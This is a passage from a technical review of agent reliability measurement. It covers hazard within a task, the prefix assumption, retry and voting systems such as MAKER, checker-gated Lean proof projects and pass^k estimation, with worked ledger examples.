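The last two columns give the average success rate when success is calculated separately for groups with different reliabilities. In the first, half of the combinations of model and task have a per-step reliability of 0.99 and half have 0.23. The mean is still 0.61, but success at eight steps is 46%, nearly all of it from the reliable half. In the last column, 30% of the combinations have a reliability of 0.9978, 24% have 0.92 and 46% have 0.195. This mix also averages 0.61 and reproduces all five of Mittal's projections. A match is easy to get with this many adjustable numbers, so it shows only that averaging could have produced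 the projections.

Mittal's published results for the task of following a hidden chain show that the combinations differ enough to cause a gap of this kind. At eight hops, success ranged from zero for three models to 87% for the best. The eighth root of each success rate gives a per-hop reliability between 0 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.58. Raising that mean to the eighth power predicts about 1% success, but the nine models averaged 29%. This is one task of four, and the paper doesn't explain how the projection was calculated, but the released runs could settle the question.

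If averaging is the explanation, the projected curve does not describe any actual agent. Its hazard falls from about 10% of the remaining runs per step over the first eight steps to 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100, whereas Mittal argues that the hazard rises during a run. A team whose agent has a reliability of 0.92 per step might read the projection as a 24% chance of finishing 100 steps. At a constant hazard, the agent's real chance would be 0.02%.

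### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what data like METR's can reveal about the hazard within a task. The analysis gives each task an unobserved frailty Z, a multiplier on its hazard, so that an attempt succeeds with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

At every point in a run, the risk of a violation is twice as high for a task with Z = 2 as for one with Z = 1. The shape k is the same for all tasks, and the distribution of Z doesn't change with task length.

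Zhao proves that one run per task gives only a lower bound on k, the Weibull shape within each task. If a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results has a shape of 0.6, k could be 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not show which. The same holds for METR's curve, with β in place of the Weibull shape. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, mixed tasks of different difficulty, and got a fitted shape of 0.53.

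Running each task at least twice makes it possible to estimate k by plotting the share of tasks on which both runs succeed (pass^2) next to the ordinary success curve. Two runs of a task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a longer task with twice the accumulated hazard. That task is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), but only 1.41 times as long if k is 2, so the horizontal distance between the two curves depends on k.

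Take a group of tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, and suppose that β is 0.8:

| Shape within each task | One run succeeds | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 50% | 33% |
| 1 (constant) | 50% | 36% |
| 2 (rising) | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises during each task, each task's curve is steep. The pooled curve can then be as shallow as METR's only if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, in which case two runs of the same task will usually have the same outcome.

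Zhao applied this method to METR's public data. In the newer release, GPT-5's ordinary success curve has a β of about 0.79, which would imply a falling hazard if the curve were read as a survival curve. But the estimate of k from repeated runs is 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.8, so the hazard seems to rise. The interval was entirely above 1 for nine of the ten leading models in that release. Zhao also mentions an anonymous paper under review that used a different method on METR's data and also found shape parameters above 1.

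The result is less solid than nine out of ten suggests. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, excluding those with estimated times, none of the ten intervals was entirely above 1. The method also requires repeated runs of a task to be independent. Runs launched together may share a server fault, for example, which would make them agree too often and raise the estimate of k. Only five models had enough data to compare runs from different batches, and three of them still had intervals above 1.

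### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of k would not show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run. METR's data cover short and long tasks but don't include separate scores for the first hour of a long task. Interpreting the difference between short and long tasks as a change in hazard requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

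Suppose an operator tests agents F and G on ledgers of 24 and 48 records and looks only at whether each ledger is clean at the end:

| | 24-record ledgers clean at the end | 48-record ledgers clean at record 24 | 48-record ledgers clean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Agent G | 80% | 71% | 50% |

Agent F meets the prefix assumption. On the long ledgers, it violates the protocol in 20% of episodes during the first half and in 37.5% of the remaining episodes during the second, so its hazard rises. Agent G violates the protocol in 29% of the remaining episodes in each half. Its hazard on the long ledgers is constant but higher from the start than on the short ones. For both agents, the operator sees 80% of episodes finish without a violation on the short ledgers and 50% on the long ones.

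Zhao proves that this problem is general. As long as success falls with task length, a single survival curve that satisfies the prefix assumption can fit the results, whatever happened on the early steps. Final results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, for example if longer tasks have a higher success rate than shorter ones. No statistical method can solve this, because the data don't include the result at record 24 of the long ledgers.

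### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four experiments to get that observation, using a simple arithmetic task. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies the last value by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. For example, if the starting number is 3 and the first entries are 2 and 1, the first value is 7. The model can reason at any length, then gives all the values in one answer. Every value stays between 0 and 9, so later steps don't involve larger numbers. Each 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task.

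In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task was 24 steps long and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it was 48 steps long. The model did worse on the long version of 65 tasks, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

Every task has its own control, so if length had no effect, a task's two versions would be interchangeable and the difference between them would be as likely to be negative as positive. Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the 100 differences 20,000 times. Fewer than one in 10,000 of these repetitions gave an average as large as the observed 15.5 percentage points.

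In further experiments with new tasks, the differences for the same model were between 9.5 and 14 points. Twenty-four steps were too easy for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96 and found a difference of 31.5 points on the first 48. The prefix assumption failed each time, always in the same direction.

For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the extra failures in the longer task came in the last few steps that both versions had in common. In one experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24, among runs that had been correct until then, was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. At step 6, the two versions were practically equal. For gpt-oss-20b, the effect was spread over more of the steps.

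### Longer lists, and a rise within the run

A 48-step prompt has longer lists as well as a request for more values. To separate these, Zhao added versions that contained the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. The effect then splits into three parts, here in percentage points of runs lost:

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction to output only the first half | −3.3 | 3.3 |
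| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values (and dropping the instruction) | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole effect, within the margin of error. For gpt-oss-20b, they account for about half, and being asked for more values also hurt performance. Part of that harm may come from the 69 of its 800 runs at length 96 that had no readable answer. Counting all 69 runs as correct would still leave a total difference of at least 22.8 points.

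The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to cause the usual problems with long contexts. The model may lose its place more easily in a longer list. Of its 100 first errors on steps 19 to 24 of the long version, 74 could have come from reading an entry one or two places away. But with such small numbers, many errors fit a misreading by chance, and across the experiments more than a third also matched an entry five or six places away. The longer lists also led the model to write 42% more text, so the extra reasoning could have caused the errors instead.

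Zhao's data also show the hazard rising within the long runs, without relying on the prefix assumption. If a run's hazard is constant or falling, its chance of being correct through step 2t is at least the square of its chance of being correct through step t. In the pilot, the share of runs that were correct through step 48 was 49.5 percentage points below this minimum, so the hazard must have risen in at least some of the tasks. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short tasks, so the later steps were not harder in themselves.

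An operator can apply a simple version of this rule to an ordinary survival curve. If S(50) is 80%, S(100) should be at least 64%, the square of 80%, unless the hazard rises in some episodes. Mixing easy and hard ledgers can only raise S(100) above that square, so a result clearly below 64% is good evidence of a rise. A higher result is inconclusive, because mixing could have hidden a rise.

So the hazard did rise in these experiments, but estimates based only on final results overstated the increase. In the first replication, the estimate of k was 5.2 from final results and 3.6 when Zhao followed the same long runs step by step. METR's data may contain a similar exaggeration if tasks that take people longer also give the agent more material to handle from the beginning, which nobody has measured.

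The evidence on this point is still narrow. Zhao tested two fairly small open models on one artificial task, without tools or multiple turns. Under the same conditions, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of the short version was 1.8% in one set of tasks and 5.4% in another. Zhao wrote down the plan for the main analyses before seeing the results but did not deposit it with an outside registry.

### A test for protocol studies

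A protocol study can test the prefix assumption more easily than METR can, because its checker already judges every step. For the ledger, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write 100 ledgers of 200 transactions, and make a short version of each from its first 100 transactions.
2. Choose record 100 as the checkpoint before running anything.
3. Run both versions of every ledger eight times, in random order, so that a change in the model or the server affects both equally.
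4. For each ledger, take the share of short runs that are clean through record 100 and subtract the same share for the long runs.
5. Average the 100 differences, and flip their signs at random to see how often chance gives an average as large.

Whether the test is necessary depends on how the agent receives its work. If transactions arrive one at a time and nothing reveals how many will follow, the agent receives the same input through record 100 in both versions. The prefix assumption then holds by design, and a difference between the versions would point to a fault in the test. The assumption can fail when the agent receives the full list at the start, when the instructions mention the number of records, or when longer jobs come with more tools or a larger budget.

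If the agent writes one record per turn, the evaluator can save money by stopping the long runs at the checkpoint, since the agent doesn't know it will be stopped. This cuts the test from 240,000 steps to 160,000, but the evaluator then learns nothing about records 101 to 200.

Using the same ledgers at both lengths makes the test more sensitive. Zhao randomly split the tasks from two experiments so that half were observed at each length. This unpaired comparison detected the effect in every split for one experiment but in only 76% of splits for the other.

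If the average difference is close to zero and its confidence interval is narrow, the evaluator can combine short and long runs to estimate the hazard over the first 100 records. Otherwise, each survival curve applies only to ledgers of the length tested, and an operator with 100-record ledgers should use the curve from 100-record runs, even if there are more long runs.

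## Measuring systems that retry, reset or vote

A survival curve for first violations ends each episode at the first record the checker rejects, but many working systems continue after a rejection. The software may return an error message and let the agent try again, start a fresh agent from the last good record, or ask several agents and use the majority answer. In such a system, a first violation may not appear in the finished ledger, so S(t) can be close to zero even though nearly every ledger the club receives is correct.

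### Counting violations and repairs

Suppose an agent keeps ten ledgers of 100 records each, and the software allows three attempts per record. The checker rejects 40 of the 1,000 first attempts. Second attempts fix 30 of these, and third attempts fix another six. For the remaining four, the software stores the faulty record, marks it for a clerk, and gives the agent the correct balance to continue from.

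| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw violations | rejected first attempts per 1,000 steps | 40 |
| Delivered violations | violations left after all repairs, per 1,000 steps | 4 |
| Average time between violations | steps divided by violations | 25 raw, 250 delivered |
| Repair probability | repaired violations as a share of all violations | 90% |
| Repair cost | extra calls per 1,000 steps | 50 |

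If the hazard were constant, 1.7% of 100-record ledgers would be completed without a rejected attempt, but 67% would reach the club without a faulty record.

The log also shows whether a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The agent fails 4% of first attempts, so if each retry were independent and all records were equally hard, about two of the 40 second attempts would fail, but ten did. Either some records are harder than others or the agent tends to repeat its mistake, and in both cases adding more retries will help less than it would if every attempt had a 4% chance of failing.

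Some repairs come several records after the violation, as when an agent notices at record 35 that its balance has been wrong since record 30. The operator therefore has to set a deadline, such as ten records, and count a violation as unrepaired if it is still there when the deadline passes. The time to the first unrepaired violation replaces T in the usual survival estimate. It's best to date the event to the deadline, since nobody can know before then whether the agent will repair the violation.

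When errors are repaired late, a count of violations per 1,000 steps can refer to either the rejected records or the errors that caused them. Agent B in the first example had 100 rejected records in 10,000, or ten per 1,000, but they came from five errors, or 0.5 per 1,000. The first rate measures how much of the ledger is wrong, and the second measures how often the agent makes an error.

The average time between violations doesn't show whether they cluster, so it is useful to record each gap. If an agent usually lasts 60 steps before its first violation but only 15 between a repair and the next violation, the repair may have left something in the context that makes violations more likely. Difficult ledgers could produce the same pattern, because they lead to more violations and so supply most of the second and third gaps. Comparing gaps within the same ledger removes much of that problem.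 The last gap in each episode is censored, because the episode ends before the next violation.

Besides requiring extra calls, repair can create duplicates and take up people's time. If the connection drops after the server has stored record 21 but before confirming it, resending the record creates a duplicate. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, LIMBO, giving each write a unique label so that the server could recognize repeats cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In a third study they cite, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

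### Separate figures for the model and the system

A count of the violations that reach the final output depends on both the model and the software around it. In the Chinese chess endgames, for example, the best models made illegal moves fairly often but lost few games because of them. An operator who drops the retries to save money or swaps in a cheaper model needs to know how much each part contributed. Every evaluation of a system with repairs should therefore report separate figures for the model alone and for the whole system.

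First-attempt accuracy inside the system can overstate the bare model's accuracy, because repairs can keep faulty records out of the context, and models tend to make fewer new errors when the context contains fewer of their earlier ones. To measure the bare model, the evaluator has to run the same ledgers without retries and leave the errors in place.

The checker that triggers retries shouldn't be the only one that scores the result. If the software retries until a schema validator accepts the record, every stored record will fit the schema, even if its balances are wrong. Agents that check for errors themselves also tend to miss wrong values that look valid. In a study of faulty tools that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported a problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

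### A model with clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much repair matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that could still be repaired, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. The shares of clean and contaminated runs therefore change as follows:

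clean(t) = (1 − q) × clean(t−1) + r × contaminated(t−1)

contaminated(t) = q × clean(t−1) + (1 − r − b) × contaminated(t−1)

The earlier model of repair, from *Faith and Fate*, had no failed state, so its share of correct runs could level off above zero. In the present model, every run eventually fails unless b is zero, and repair only delays the failure.

Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5% as an illustration and vary r. After 100 steps, the model gives:

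| Recovery rate r | Errors that end in failure | Runs not failed | Runs clean at step 100 | Runs that never had an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% | 44% | 36% | 5% |
| 25% | 17% | 64% | 58% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 77% | 73% | 5% |

The last column gives the ordinary S(100) for first violations, which stays at 5% while the share of runs that avoid failure rises from 11% to 77%.

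The second column shows the reason for the rise. After an error, the agent either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(r + b). A recovery rate of only 5% per step halves the share of errors that end in failure. On these numbers, that helps as much as halving the error rate q with no recovery, which also leaves 31% of runs unfailed.

An evaluator can estimate all three rates by counting. Agent B's runs contained 99 steps that followed a wrong record, and the agent corrected the balance at four of them, so r was about 4%. However, B always took exactly twenty records to correct itself, whereas under the model the chance of repair is the same at every step. A plot of repair times would show the mismatch.

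The values of q, b and r in the table are invented, and real recovery rates may be low. Wang and colleagues found that when agents in failed runs hit a problem, they often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form. Resets don't necessarily solve this. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

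### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined resets and votes in a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of 2025 could usually list the moves for five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

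MAKER asks for only one move per call:

1. A call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It sees nothing else from the run.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The software makes more calls with the same input until one answer leads every other by k votes.
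5. The next step starts from the winning answer's position.

Because each call starts fresh, the context never grows, and the model can't imitate mistakes in its earlier answers. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and set k to 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Without voting, the model would have had no chance of completing the full run without an error. Its error rate was about one in a thousand, so at a constant rate half of its runs would have gone wrong within about 700 moves. If that rate held throughout, the three million or more calls in the full run included roughly 3,000 wrong answers. The zero in the paper's title refers to errors among the moves that won the vote.

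### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose each call gives the correct answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for the vote, since wrong answers that differ would divide their votes. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k, and swap every correct vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever its length, so those are the odds that the vote picks the correct answer. As a probability:

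P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99% accuracy, a single call has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of three raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of four to about 96 million to 1. To find the survival of a whole run, raise P(correct) to the power of the number of steps:

| Lead k | Wrong decisions expected, p = 99% | Survival over 1,048,575 steps, p = 99% | Survival, p = 99.9% | Calls per step, p = 99% |
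|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 107 | about 0 | 35% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 99.9% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.99% | 4.08 |

At 99% accuracy per step, going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes a third more calls and raises survival from 34% to 99%. The lead k needed for a given survival grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more calls per step than long ones. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success. By their formula, k = 3 achieves this if the error rate is at most 0.36%, and gpt-4.1-mini met that limit on a sample of moves.

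The votes also have to be on small steps. If each call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 0.004% of calls would get every move right, and matching correct answers would take a very long time to appear. By the formula, the total cost would be about 17,000 times that of voting on single moves. With 100 moves per call, the cost would only double.

### Why malformed answers were a warning

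Meyerson and colleagues first used a repairing parser, which tried to extract the intended answer from badly formatted output so that correct moves would not be discarded. They found that format errors tended to come from calls in which the reasoning had already gone wrong.

Long answers had the same cause. In one example, the model correctly noted that disk 1 was on top of a peg, but then treated disk 2, directly underneath it, as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves, when under the strategy there should have been only one. It kept rechecking the same moves until it reached the 2,048-token limit mid-answer. Once answers passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose steeply, to around 10%.

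Discarding overlong answers barely changed the average error rate, because few answers were that long. It had more effect on errors that several calls made on the same step. For the first two votes on every move, Meyerson and colleagues let answers run to 2,048 tokens and counted the steps on which both votes were wrong. If errors were independent, a run of a million steps should have had at most one or two such steps. There were many more, especially with the repairing parser. Certain positions seem to confuse the model repeatedly, and the repairing parser turned each confused answer into a valid vote. The stricter parser, which also rejected any position with a missing or duplicate disk, left fewer of these shared errors.

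Rejecting a good answer requires only one more call, whereas accepting a confused one can change the result of the vote, so it made sense for MAKER's parser to be stricter than the software reading its output required. If the parser discards 5% of answers, the number of calls rises by about 5%. An evaluator who wants the model's raw violation rate still has to count the discarded answers.

### What the voting result depends on

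The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and that the votes on a step are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. That was encouraging, but a sample of this size could miss a kind of failure that affects 0.03% of moves, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

One such move occurred at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other step. In both of the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model read the list of disks on one peg upside down and took disk 14 for the top one, although disk 2 was on top. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates and split the wrong votes.

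A few steps like this can ruin a run without noticeably changing average accuracy. If ten of the million steps had an accuracy of 60% and the rest were perfect, voting with a required lead of three would get all ten right only 7% of the time. If accuracy at some step falls below 50% and the wrong calls agree, more votes make the correct answer less likely to win. At 40%, it wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three and only 16% with a lead of four. Varying the wording of the prompt between votes might help, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, because the calls would be less likely to share a misreading.

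MAKER also received a complete plan. The researchers divided the task into single moves in advance, and the prompt instructed the model to move disk 1 clockwise on every other turn and, in between, to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. Besides these instructions, each call needed only the current position and the previous move. The ledger could work in much the same way, with the last record and the new transaction as input, but many office tasks are harder to divide into such steps. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which agents also vote on how to divide the task, and it reached a perfect score on multiplying five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. These results are promising, but multiplication is a much shorter task than the disk puzzle.

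Voting may not be the best tool for a formal protocol. Both wrong answers at step 10,241 put a large disk on a small one, so a short program that checks moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected them. Voting is more useful where no program can check the answer, such as when deciding which account a payment belongs to.

Finally, the result comes from a single run. If all steps carry the same risk, a million steps without an error mean that the system's error rate is probably below about one in 350,000. But a system with that error rate would complete only 5% of such runs, so one success leaves the chance of completing a million steps without an error very uncertain.

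### Proofs with a checker in the loop

The largest published runs of agents under a rigid protocol produced mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every logical step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The proof is 13 million lines long.

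The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent picks an open statement and submits a proof, which the platform accepts only if Lean does. The tree keeps the state of the project outside any agent's context, and a rejected proof does not affect the accepted ones.

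Lean's error messages also help agents repair their code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, an account of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes a file that failed with the message "Ambiguous term". The agent worked out that two mathematical objects in the library were both called Gamma and decided to write the full name.

Lean checks proofs, but it can't determine whether an unproved statement is true or worth proving. Agents therefore reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review before another agent found a counterexample. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma, so such errors wouldn't have made the final theorem wrong, but agents could have wasted days trying to prove one.

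The platform compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems as one project outside the platform. A second program confirmed that the project proved the intended theorem, and an independently written kernel accepted every part. This is much stronger evidence than a count of accepted steps, because it covers the whole result and doesn't depend on the checker the agents used. Verdicts can still change with the software version. When the project later moved to a newer version of Lean and its mathematical library, 5,672 of the proof files needed individual repair.

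In October, Axiom Math announced an even larger proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument and had to take another route. An agent that faithfully copied an argument like that could still have its proof rejected, so not every rejection is the agent's mistake.

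Both projects show that agents can produce very large, fully valid results when a reliable checker screens each submission before it is recorded. The finished proofs don't show how often the agents broke the rules along the way. The final proof would contain no violations whether Lean had rejected 10% of submissions, requiring about 1.1 attempts per theorem on average, or 90%, requiring ten.

The token count doesn't show how many attempts each proof took. Anthropic's agents proved about 30,300 theorems, including some that the final proof didn't use, at an average of roughly 200,000 output tokens each. That could be one long attempt or twenty short ones, and it also includes planning and reviews. One agent remarked that a 7,300-line proof had gone through on the first try, so first-try acceptance was apparently worth noting, at least for a proof of that length. Calculating a raw violation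 rate would require a log of every attempt, including those the agents tested on their own before submitting to the platform.

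## Choosing the figures to report and the number of runs

Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the summary figure the evaluator reports. Suppose agent H starts 15% of its ledgers in the wrong format and never corrects the format. In its other ledgers, the first record is always right, and each later record has a 0.1% chance of an isolated error. Agent J has a 0.4% chance of an isolated error at every record.

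| What the operator wants to know | Figure | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many 20-record ledgers will be clean? | S(20) | 83% | **92%** |
| How many 200-record ledgers will be clean? | S(200) | **70%** | 45% |
| How long can a ledger be if half may fail? | 50% horizon | **532** | 173 |
| How long if one in five may fail? | 80% horizon | **62** | 56 |
| How long if one in a hundred may fail? | 99% horizon | 1 | **3** |
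| How much of a 500-record ledger gets through before a strict parser halts? | restricted mean, limit 500 | **335** | 216 |
| How many records will a clerk have to correct? | violations per 1,000 steps | 151 | **4** |

The survival curves cross at about record 54. J is the better choice for a club whose ledgers have 20 records, but an evaluator who reported only the 50% horizon would recommend H by three to one. The clerk is better off with J at any length, because H's bad ledgers are wrong throughout.

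When the operator knows how long the ledgers will be, survival at that length is the most direct figure to report. A horizon is more useful when the operator can choose the length, for example when deciding how often to hand over to a fresh agent. It should be calculated at the reliability the work requires, which is rarely 50%. The restricted mean (the area under the survival curve up to a limit) suits tasks where the work done before the first violation is still useful.

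An agent can score better on per-step measures by giving up early. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before its errors could multiply. This is another reason to treat an early stop as a violation.

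### pass^k and repeated runs

The best-known reliability figure for agents is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where many people bring the same problem in different words. In the benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change orders or flight bookings. A program then compares the final database with the one correct outcome. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

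With the same 61% chance of success on every task, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of 2%. The much higher result means that it almost always succeeded on some tasks and often failed on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats such a gap as a sign of hidden differences between tasks or runs.

To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and averages

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

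over the tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If six of eight runs of a ledger are clean, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of those choices contain only clean ones. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%.

The shortcut (6/8)^4 gives 32%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it is biased upward because it can count the same clean run more than once. If a ledger is clean half the time, its true pass^4 is 6.25%. Over repeated sets of eight runs, the shortcut would average 11%, while the unbiased formula would average 6.25%.

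Agent H shows how pass^k differs from survival. Its S(20) is 83% whether it uses the wrong format at random or always on the same 15% of ledgers. But its pass^8 on 20-record ledgers is 23% if the errors are random and 73% if they always occur on the same ledgers. (Agent J's pass^8 is 53% if all ledgers are equally hard.) Pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat a result, while survival measures how long it lasts within a run. Pass^k counts a failure at record 2 the same as one at record 19.

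It also applies only to repeats of the same task. If a club keeps eight different ledgers and needs them all clean, the right calculation is the single-run rate raised to the eighth power, which is 23% for agent H in both cases.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured pass^k on newer models. They ran 507 office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each:

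| Model | One attempt succeeds | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks. Its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so an operator who could identify those tasks could rely on it for much of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of tasks. This measure, called pass@k, is the relevant one if a checker can pick out a successful attempt. These figures can't be used to predict whether an agent would get through 500 records without failing, because the tasks required only about four to nine actions on average.

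A stricter success criterion also shortens horizons. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, analyzed METR's data and found that the 50% horizon was about 2.3 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed.

### Consistency scores that ignore success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants, although accuracy rose much more. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

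Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. They designed it to ignore whether the agent succeeds, so a task the agent always fails gets a perfect 1. Agent C from the first example, which broke the protocol at record 100 of every ledger, would also score 1. The score is also biased upward when there are few runs. With five runs per task, a task the agent completes half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

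*SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate. An agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest would get the maximum ratio of 1. Either score is informative only alongside the success rate.

### Four measures from 23,392 episodes

Most studies of repeated runs don't vary the length of the tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, did both. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in four classes ranging from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with and three times without a scratchpad for notes, which made 23,392 completed episodes. The study proposes four measures:

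- The reliability decay curve plots pass^k against task length.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for completed subtasks.
- The meltdown onset point is the first step at which the agent's mix of tools over five steps becomes unusually disorderly.

Although the first measure is defined with pass^k, the published tables give single-attempt success. Without the scratchpad, single-attempt success averaged 76% on the shortest tasks and 60%, 51% and 52% on successively longer ones. The decline varied with the kind of work. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where a task that takes a person an hour may need fewer than ten tool calls. On a ledger with equally weighted records, partial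 credit would be the same as per-step accuracy.

The variance factor adds little information beyond the average success rates. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, for which this formula gives a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the calculated and reported factors are both 1.26. A high factor mostly reflects a success rate that started near 100% and moved toward 50%, though Khanal and colleagues interpret it as a sign of capability.

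The meltdown measure needs validation before anyone relies on it. It would miss an agent stuck repeating the same call, because using only one tool counts as perfectly orderly. Khanal and colleagues have not yet compared its results with a full set of hand-labeled episodes.

### Whether success falls faster than geometric decay

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk. To test this, they treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. If the risk were constant and independent, a model that completes a share p of short tasks would complete p² of medium ones and p⁴ of long ones. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33% on long tasks, but the model completed 22%.

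That is one of their clearest examples, and the full table is less favorable:

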